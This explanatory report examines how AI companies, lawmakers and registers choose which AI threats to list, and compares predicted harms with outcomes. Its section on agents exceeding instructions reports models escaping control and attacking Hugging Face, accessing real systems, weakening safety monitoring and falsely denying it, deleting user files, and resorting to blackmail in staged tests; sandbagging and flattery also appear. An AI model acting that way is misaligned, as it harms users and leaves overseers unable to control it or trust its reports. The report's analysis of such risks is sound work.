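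Sometimes it is best to learn more about a poorly understood threat before ranking it. The value of information is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if someone learned more before making it.

Suppose the $50 billion threat has an even chance of being real. If it is real, it happens once in 50 years, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year; otherwise it never happens. The average expected loss is $0.5 billion a year, the same as before. A safeguard that would remove the threat costs $0.3 billion a year, so without further information it is worth building.

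A perfect study would reveal whether the threat is real. There is a 50% chance that it is, and society would pay for the safeguard only in that case. The average cost would fall from $0.3 billion to $0.15 billion, so the study is worth up to $0.15 billion for each year the decision lasts.

If the study gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, as a real study might, there is an 80% chance that the threat is real after a positive result, and the safeguard is still worth building. After a negative result, the chance is 20% and the expected loss is $0.2 billion, which is less than the safeguard costs. The average cost is now $0.25 billion, so even this unreliable study is worth $0.05 billion a year.

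The study is worth nothing if no result could change the decision. If the safeguard cost $2 billion a year, for example, it would be too expensive even if the threat were known to be real. A threat's research priority can therefore differ from its rank in the catalogue. A well-understood threat may rank high and need little study, while an experiment on an uncertain, low-ranked threat may be justified because the result would decide whether to build a safeguard.

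An agency can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop writing stories. Carpenter and colleagues recommend another round only while its expected benefits, including better estimates and new defences, exceed the cost of writing and grading the story. But the agency has to guess the value of the next story before anyone has thought of it. Pascal's mugging is again a problem, because a large enough imagined loss makes almost any study look worthwhile.

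A small research budget is easier to defend if it goes first to cheap tests that could lower the estimated chance of a whole scenario. In the five-step story of an AI-made financial crisis, each step had a 70% chance, so the whole story had about a 17% chance. Researchers could test whether people believe a false story about their bank strongly enough to say they would withdraw their savings. If the results lowered the estimated chance of a bank run from 70% to 7%, the estimate for the whole story would drop to about 1.7%, and researchers would not need to settle how quickly a government would step in.

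## How do AI companies, lawmakers and public registers decide which threats to list?

AI companies rarely publish estimates of expected loss for the threats they list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies and found that none publishes probability or severity scores for the risks it models. Instead, companies mostly list a threat and test for it if it meets certain conditions. These conditions differ so much that in 2025 Google added a threat five months after OpenAI had removed it.

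### OpenAI's contest for new threats

OpenAI's 2023 request for unusual misuses was part of a contest called the Preparedness Challenge. OpenAI wanted to find less obvious dangers and to recruit people for Preparedness, a new team that would assess catastrophic risks. It offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits for using its models.

The team graded hundreds of entries on technical rigour, uniqueness, the scale of the potential damage and clarity. It did not grade them on probability, although the entry form had asked for "probable" misuses. Technical rigour was the criterion closest to probability, because some entrants built a proof of concept, which shows that at least one step of a scenario works. The best entries also explained what an attacker would gain by using AI.

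OpenAI published the titles of nine winning entries. Besides the financial crisis, their subjects included impeding people's access to medical care and finding targets for blackmail. Another was about ransomware, which criminals had been using for years. So although the contest rewarded uniqueness, OpenAI gave a prize to an entry about a familiar harm, perhaps because the entrant explained well what AI would change.

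About 70% of entrants stressed that AI could make malicious people more persuasive, for example in radicalising others online or influencing politics. OpenAI had prompted this answer, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Persuasion came first in the company's list of four risk areas, and the sample answer on the entry form involved deceiving workers. The form also offered entrants models that could transcribe speech, talk and make pictures. The grading rewarded uniqueness, which counted against an idea that hundreds of entrants shared. None of the nine titles mentions radicalisation, polarisation or political influence.

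### OpenAI's five conditions

The contest belonged to a workstream on "unknown unknowns" in the first version of OpenAI's safety framework. The main text of the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), no longer describes such a workstream, but it does give explicit conditions for listing a threat. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it creates a risk that is:

- **plausible**: someone can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI leads to severe harm
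- **measurable**: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm
- **severe**: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage
- **net new**: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI
- **instantaneous or irremediable**: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right

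The AI-made financial crisis would easily pass the tests of severity and speed. It is also plausible in this weak sense, because its inventor has described a route. But it is hard to call "measurable", since nobody can test whether a panic would spread. It is also doubtful that the threat is "net new", because rumours have started bank runs before, and OpenAI would have to argue that AI makes them much cheaper or larger. AI-assisted intrusion does better on both criteria, even though it is less novel. An old crime counts as new if AI sharply lowers its cost, and researchers have many tests of hacking skill.

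OpenAI judges that three areas currently meet all five conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It puts other worrying capabilities into Research Categories, for which it promises to develop threat models and tests. These include a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, and "sandbagging" (performing differently in safety tests than in real use).

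OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to its research list in 2025. It explained that the necessary expertise is classified, materials are hard to get, and nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. None of this makes a nuclear explosion less severe. A rule that requires a test favours threats that researchers already know how to measure, and a newly imagined threat rarely comes with one. The research list partly makes up for this if someone is working on the missing tests.

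OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. It said persuasion did not fit the criteria but didn't say which one it failed. It may have been the last, since opinions usually shift slowly and other people can argue back. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, which ban political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations. The removal was not necessarily a mistake, but readers who want to check it have to guess which criterion persuasion failed.

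OpenAI was still using this framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had promised to revise the framework, but the changes it described were to monitoring, training and security, not to the list of threats.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says it has leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, who all report to the head of safety. Those are the three tracked areas, and it is not obvious who below the head of safety would look for a threat outside them.

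### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chooses its threats mainly by priority. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, covers the catastrophic risks that the company prioritises most and is "not designed to be comprehensive". By "catastrophic" Anthropic means harms such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It sets four thresholds:

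- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- AI that people rely on heavily in sensitive settings and that could plausibly carry out sabotage
- AI that can automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams

None of these thresholds covers cyberattacks, which almost everyone else lists. The third is the most speculative, because nobody has seen sabotage by an AI system raise the odds of a global catastrophe, yet Anthropic asks for precautions once such sabotage is plausible. Anthropic selects threats by the size of their worst outcome, so its policy includes this one and omits cyberattacks, even though they are documented.

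Ease of measurement also affects what Anthropic evaluates. The fourth threshold mentions research in energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research. One reason it gives is that AI research is easier to assess than the other fields. Anthropic publishes a record of its revisions. Anthropic (2026) says it changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May to "better track the threat model of concern".

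Google lists more dangers from misuse. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model may risk severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, sorts the framework's risks into two groups. The first is misuse, which includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The second covers automated AI research and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

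Google added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. The entry covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google told Axios that it had developed new tests for this. The two companies could read the same published research on persuasion, so they probably disagreed more about what belongs on a list of severe risks than about the evidence.

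### Listing threats by law

California's SB 53 has a closed list. A catastrophic risk under this law is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
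- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

With a closed list, companies know what the law requires and a court can tell whether they have complied. But the wording leaves out some well-evidenced threats. Criminals who direct an AI system step by step during an intrusion are providing human oversight, so their attack doesn't fit the second item. The words "single incident" exclude damage that builds up across attacks. If criminals used AI to rob 1,000 firms of $2 million each in separate attacks, the total would be $2 billion, but each attack would fall far below the limit. The law also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, a condition similar to OpenAI's "net new" one.

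Only the legislature can add a new kind of threat to this list, by amending the law. Under SB 53, a state agency considers each year whether to update some definitions, but these determine which models and developers the law covers, not which harms count as catastrophic.

The European Union combines a fixed list with a search for further risks. Companies can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, starting with possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then consider what they know about the model, similar models and past incidents, along with anything EU officials and their scientific advisers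 have passed on. They ask whether a harm would spread quickly, set off other harms or be hard to reverse. They must write scenarios for any risk that qualifies as "systemic", which roughly means that it comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely.

On paper, this is the most open of the official entry rules. A company could start with the AI-made bank panic, note how fast it would spread, and list it without waiting for an example. But a company can also go through the whole process and find nothing. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules. It lists only the four risks that the Code names. The search for further risks has added nothing to OpenAI's public list so far, and OpenAI doesn't say there which others it considered.

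The law brought persuasion back to OpenAI's list under the name of harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as "exploratory". It sets three tiers of danger for every other risk but none for this one, and it argues that monitoring models after release works better than testing them beforehand. So lawmakers can require a company to list a threat again before the company has any way of measuring it. OpenAI's document for regulators sets the bar for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while its older document sets it at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

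The same threats fare differently under each set of rules.

| Threat | OpenAI's 2025 framework | Anthropic's policy | Google's framework | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI in large cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Listed | Only if the AI acts without meaningful oversight | Listed |
| AI helps someone build a nuclear weapon | Under study | No separate threshold | Listed | Listed | Listed |
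| AI changes political views on a large scale | Removed | No threshold | Listed | Not listed | Listed |
| An AI system escapes its developer's control | Under study | Partly, as sabotage | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| AI causes a bank panic | Not listed | No threshold | Perhaps, as manipulation | Not listed | Perhaps, as manipulation or a further risk |

The bank panic is the only one that nobody lists by name. If it is covered at all, it is as an example of a broader category. Broad categories can therefore cover a novel threat before anyone has thought of it, but nobody is likely to design a test for that threat until someone has thought of it.

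### How well companies look for new threats

Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. In their evaluation, first published in December 2025, they scored each policy against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the company doesn't mention a practice, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, 50% that it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% that its approach has no room for improvement. One of two researchers first scored each part, and two more checked the results for consistency.

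All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on identifying new kinds of risk. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that their red-teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks". No company described a process meant to discover threats that nobody had listed. Overall scores were also low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best existing version of every practice would score 54% overall, but it would still score only 10% on identifying new risks.

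The evaluators counted only commitments in the policies themselves, so the result doesn't show what companies do in practice. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper but got no credit for it because the evaluators couldn't tell whether the practice had continued. Companies may be searching for new threats without promising to, or may promise a search and do it badly. The evaluators disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's policy, which came third overall. They assessed the version of Anthropic's policy from before its complete rewrite in February 2026. None of the companies appears to have replied publicly to the finding about new risks.

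Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four kinds of risk, usually without explaining why they leave out others. Cohere, an exception, excludes nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of AI systems copying themselves because it considers studies of them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This is the strictest evidence rule of any company in the study. It keeps out speculation but makes Cohere's list depend on which threats researchers have chosen to study.

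California's law may discourage companies from making more ambitious promises. A company that breaks the promises in its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to search for unknown threats could have trouble proving that it searched hard enough, and it can avoid this problem by promising less.

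### Registers built from published work

Public registers follow different rules because their keepers don't have to build a test or a safeguard for each entry. The largest is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024. They searched more than 17,000 documents, found 43 that classified AI risks in a structured way, and copied out the 777 risks in them. They have since added more.

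A risk gets into the repository if it appears in a published classification, whether or not anyone thinks it likely. The repository lists the mistreatment of AI systems that might have feelings alongside discrimination, which has happened many times. Before a new threat is listed, someone has to write about it, someone else has to include it in a classification, and the repository's staff have to find that classification at their next update. This process favours older ideas over new ones, even when the new ones are stronger.

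How often a risk appears is not a good guide to its importance either. People who write classifications read earlier ones, so ten documents that name the same risk may all have taken it from one source. Pooling classifications is still worthwhile because, on average, the first 43 documents each covered only about a third of the repository's 23 subcategories. A company that relied on a single classification would have missed many threats that others had already described.

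The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies more on judgment. About 100 experts helped to write it, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. They limited it to "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, some of which are already causing harm while others are uncertain but potentially severe. This scope leaves out privacy, copyright and the environment, which are well documented and had sections in the previous edition. Bengio and colleagues also depend on published research, so they can say little about a threat that nobody has studied, though they have published short updates between editions to cover new findings.

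### Methods from engineering

Engineers have procedures for finding dangers that nobody has written about. The best known is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team divides a plant into sections, such as a pipe that carries cooling water to a tank, and writes down what each is supposed to do. The team then applies a fixed set of guide words to each section, including "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For the pipe, they would ask what would happen if no water reached the tank, or if it flowed backwards. For each deviation, the team notes possible causes, consequences and existing protections. The guide words prompt people to consider failures that have never happened, so the search depends less on anyone having an original idea.

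HAZOP works only if the team can say what each part is for. A bank could use it on a chatbot that tells customers their balance, and ask what would happen if the chatbot gave no balance or somebody else's. The company that made the underlying model can't do the same, because its customers use the model for everything from homework to software. "Answer the user's question" is too vague a purpose for the team to say what counts as a deviation. The number of questions also grows too fast. A plant with 50 sections, each with four quantities to check against seven guide words, would need 1,400 questions. If a model has 1,000 kinds of use and each needs 1,400 questions, the team faces 1.4 million, and the answers may change with the next model.

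Ziosi and colleagues find the same difficulty in safety standards, most of which date from before general-purpose AI. These standards start from a system's intended use, but those responsible for frontier AI must also consider unintended uses. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. One remedy is to examine each sector separately, as NIST does with profiles for particular uses. This makes the task manageable, but no single profile would cover a bank panic that involved a news site, a social network and several banks.

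Engineers also hold "what if" sessions. Unlike the intelligence method of the same name, these involve asking many short questions about the parts of a system, such as what would happen if the power failed during a refill. They need no exact statement of purpose, so they suit AI better than HAZOP does. Their weakness is that the questions depend on who attends.

A fishbone diagram starts with a harm and works back to its causes. The harm is the fish's head, and the bones are groups of causes such as people, equipment and procedures. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett recommended the method in 2023 to companies trying to build AI with human-level abilities. It is good for finding new routes to a known harm, but someone must name the harm first. Like the shortened car diagram, it may make people overlook the causes it leaves out. Companies could reduce the first problem by taking harms from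 a register and using the diagram only to look for routes.

### What to publish

Outsiders can correct a catalogue only if they can read it. SaferAI's evaluators could criticise Cohere's reasons for excluding nuclear risks because Cohere had stated them. The evaluators gave their highest scores for modelling risks to Meta and xAI, the two companies that had published concrete scenarios. Publishing a scenario also lets specialists point out an impossible step or a cheap precaution that would prevent the harm.

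Attackers can also read a published list of threats. In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about "information hazards", harms that come from spreading true information, and noted that merely drawing attention to an idea can be dangerous. In a well-known memo from 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily people could make them. Officials had drawn his attention to the weapons without giving him any instructions.

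But silence isn't always safer. Al-Qaeda's efforts with biological weapons achieved little, and defenders needed to discuss the threat to prepare for it. Experts also find it hard to judge which details are dangerous. In December 2011, an American advisory board asked two groups of scientists to withhold details of their bird flu experiments. Three months later, after reading the revised papers, the board supported publishing them.

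The danger of publishing a catalogue entry depends on how novel the threat is. Criminals already know about AI-assisted intrusion, so they learn almost nothing from a general description of it. Describing a threat that no attacker has thought of is much riskier. But such entries also most need outside criticism, because there are no incidents to check them against.

People who keep a catalogue of risks can name a harm without explaining how to cause it. OpenAI did this with the winners of its contest by publishing one-line titles that show which harms the entrants had in mind. This protects the public, but outsiders can't tell from a title whether the scenario would work. Other arrangements let a few people see more. Companies that sign the EU Code give regulators their full framework and may publish only a summary. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models with some passages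 removed, and aims to have independent outsiders review them. A company could treat its most speculative entries the same way, by publishing the harm and the reasons for its rating and showing the individual steps only to reviewers who have agreed to keep them private.

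## How have predicted AI threats compared with what has happened?

Many of the threats on these lists are now old enough to check. Each combines a prediction that AI will gain some ability with a prediction that serious harm will follow. By December 2026, the predictions about ability had mostly come true, often earlier than forecasters expected, but the record of the predictions about harm was much more mixed.

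### Persuasion

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before superhuman general intelligence. Many entrants in OpenAI's contest had the same worry. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published its *Global Risks Report 2024*, in which about 1,500 surveyed experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The report linked this risk to AI and to the many elections due in that period. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), people in the United States expected 2024 to be the "first AI election".

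The evidence at the time was thin. That January, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary, so the method existed. But nobody had shown that AI was unusually good at changing minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which found that AI was on average about as persuasive as people.

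Newer models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that leading models moved opinions more than standard campaign advertisements did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. It moved ratings 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did, and raised more than three times as much money for charity as the canvassers.

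AI seems to have won by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Among the participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

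Five months after the first version of that study, a field experiment seemed to point the other way. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

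The two studies have consistent findings about the effects of a long political argument with AI, but they differ in how much argument people were exposed to. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had agreed to talk and did so for a median of 14 minutes, while most people using a chatbot want help with something else.

Tadepalli mentions a 2026 campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If everyone who replied moved by 12.9 points, as in the experiment, the average shift among all the voters contacted would be roughly 0.2 points (0.017 × 12.9). If only those who stayed for an hour or more moved by that much, the average shift would be 0.04 points at most.

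Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. That seems right for campaigns, which have to find willing listeners. It is less reassuring about whoever controls a popular chatbot, since they could tilt it for all its users at once. An effect of one percentage point is small for an individual, but many elections are closer than that.

The elections show little sign that AI persuaded voters. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project identified only about $50,000 of AI-generated political advertising in the 2024 American campaign, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Tadepalli puts the figure for the 2026 midterms at $187 million or more, about 90% of it spent by Republicans, who lost badly. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid,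 2026) reports that James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won a Senate seat in Texas.

Tadepalli also points out that polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas effective Republican advertising should have led polls to overestimate them. This is weak evidence, because polls go wrong for many reasons and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Most of the money also went on advertisements, while the strongest experimental results come from conversations. Bode and Groome (2026) write in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions about AI's effectiveness in elections remain open.

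Foreign influence operations have mostly failed to find an audience, but there are exceptions. In October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, legitimate outlets published some of the stories, though this doesn't show that readers believed them.

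Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and a typical professional. A catalogue could instead have separate entries for AI's ability to persuade a willing listener, which now has strong evidence behind it, and for AI swinging an election, which so far has almost none.

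### Cyberattacks

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, argued that automation would let attackers send careful attacks to thousands of targets, instead of having to choose between a crude attack on thousands and a careful one on a few. The paper covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. The available evidence included some laboratory demonstrations but hardly any real attacks.

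Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a more definite forecast in January 2024. It said AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving methods attackers already used. In a later assessment of the period to 2027, it expected the most important development to be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws. It also thought capable open models would make it easier for less skilled groups to build such tools.

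These forecasts proved accurate, though the largest effect came somewhat later than the first one implied. On 3 November 2026 the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

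Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). So the rise had probably begun before the agency's experts could see it. Attackers were combining automated tools built for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little. But none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

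This is the best example of a documented threat growing as forecasters predicted. A catalogue devoted mostly to exotic attacks would have left its readers poorly prepared for the autumn of 2026. The outages that November also led to talk of a coordinated AI attack, but officials found no sign of one.

The finding warrants caution because the NCSC both made the forecast and judged whether it came true, and "a marked rise" doesn't specify an amount. The current tools are also easy to detect, so the agency may be missing attacks that are harder to detect.

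The lack of novelty may not last either. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure within two years. Scoring that prediction in 2028 will require deciding whether an attempted break-in counts or only one that does damage.

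### Biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that within two to three years AI might fill in the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack. Anthropic had spent about six months studying the question with biosecurity specialists but published few details.

The first public experiments found that access to a language model had little effect. RAND's red cell exercise showed no significant difference between plans made with and without one. In January 2024 OpenAI published a test with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Those with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers than those with only the internet, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

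Both experiments measured what people could write down, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) measured what they could do in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

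Those percentages represent only four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a real benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large improvement. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but only weak evidence against a smaller effect.

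When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards against weapons misuse as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. In *Claude 4 You*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz defended this decision, arguing that a company that might need such safeguards soon needs them now. Hong and colleagues' trial, conducted that summer, suggests that the model may have been less dangerous than Anthropic feared, but waiting for the result would have meant either releasing the model without the stricter safeguards or delaying it for months.

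The companies became more concerned about later models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's lower threshold, which covers help with known kinds of weapons. In November Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers help with new kinds of weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the tests would give warning of a sudden jump.

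Amodei's prediction about capability looks roughly right, if perhaps a little early, but there has been no known mass-casualty biological attack using AI. Judging the prediction more precisely would require another laboratory trial with current models, and the models in such trials are usually out of date by the time the results are published.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

For a long time, the idea that an AI system might do a task in ways its owners had not approved was mostly hypothetical. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it is in the way, or switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess. Some simple programs had found ways to cheat at games. In 2023, outside testers found that GPT-4 could not yet copy itself and survive on its own, though it told a worker it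 had hired that it was a person with poor eyesight.

More evidence came from staged tests in 2025, when Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional situations and found that some would resort to blackmail or corporate espionage. Critics could reasonably say that the models were playing along with a story the researchers had written. Anthropic (2025) also argued that its own models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe.

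In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). The models had been told they were in a simulation.

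By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later the company described two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

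Anthropic published its own account on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

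The behaviour is closer to the cleaning robot's than to that of a power-seeking machine. In the cases Anthropic examined after the summer incidents, the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given and never tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. But when its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still went ahead. In ordinary use, several developers have reported that an agent deleted their files or whole databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

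Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for more cases like those of the summer and found four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is about one in 120 million, but this rate is not the chance that a model misbehaves, because in nearly all of those transcripts the model had no task that involved attacking anything and no accidental route to the internet. It would be more useful to know how often a model stops when it has both. That cannot be calculated from the four cases, because nobody has said how often models met those conditions and behaved well.

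This threat, once only imagined, has now been documented, though at a much smaller scale than in the scenarios that made it famous. Anthropic has published case studies of specific failures, such as an agent altering records, to make abstract threat models more concrete. A catalogue could use the real incidents in the same way but rate the large-scale version of the threat separately, because the small cases make it more believable without showing how likely it is.

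### Psychological harm from chatbots

The predictions so far were all prominent ones, so checking them can't reveal harms that the early lists left out. Psychological harm to people who talk to chatbots is a good candidate. In 2024 and 2025, American families sued Character.AI and OpenAI, alleging that chatbots had contributed to their teenage children's suicides. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that each week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, and the figure doesn't show how many the chatbot helped or harmed.

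Lists published before 2024 did include something like this, but usually not among the serious threats.

- *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, set out 21 risks. It discussed people trusting humanlike chatbots too much, and mentioned a test in which a medical chatbot told a pretend patient to commit suicide.
- OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (March 2023) listed advice or encouragement for self-harm as a kind of harmful content.
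- *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, listed nine dangerous capabilities. It included persuasion and manipulation, but had no entry for harm to a chatbot's own users.
- The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023) tracked cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, and had no category for it either.

Warnings outside the lists were more specific. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that brief use of his simple chatbot, ELIZA, could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in an editorial whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis.

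The lists included this harm but got its scale and form wrong, much as Britain's risk register did with coronavirus. They mostly described a chatbot giving one dreadful answer, which a filter can catch. The later cases often involved weeks of conversation with a system that agreed too readily, and no single message had to look alarming. Lists of catastrophic risks also tend to select risks by how many people one event could kill, so a harm that affects users separately can grow very large without qualifying.

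In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It later said that before the release some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had released the update because other tests and users' reactions looked good. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time.

One example chosen with hindsight can't show how often early catalogues missed serious harms. To find out, someone would have to take a complete catalogue from, say, 2021, and count the listed threats that led to serious harm, the listed threats that didn't, and the serious harms that weren't listed.

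### How accurate forecasters have been

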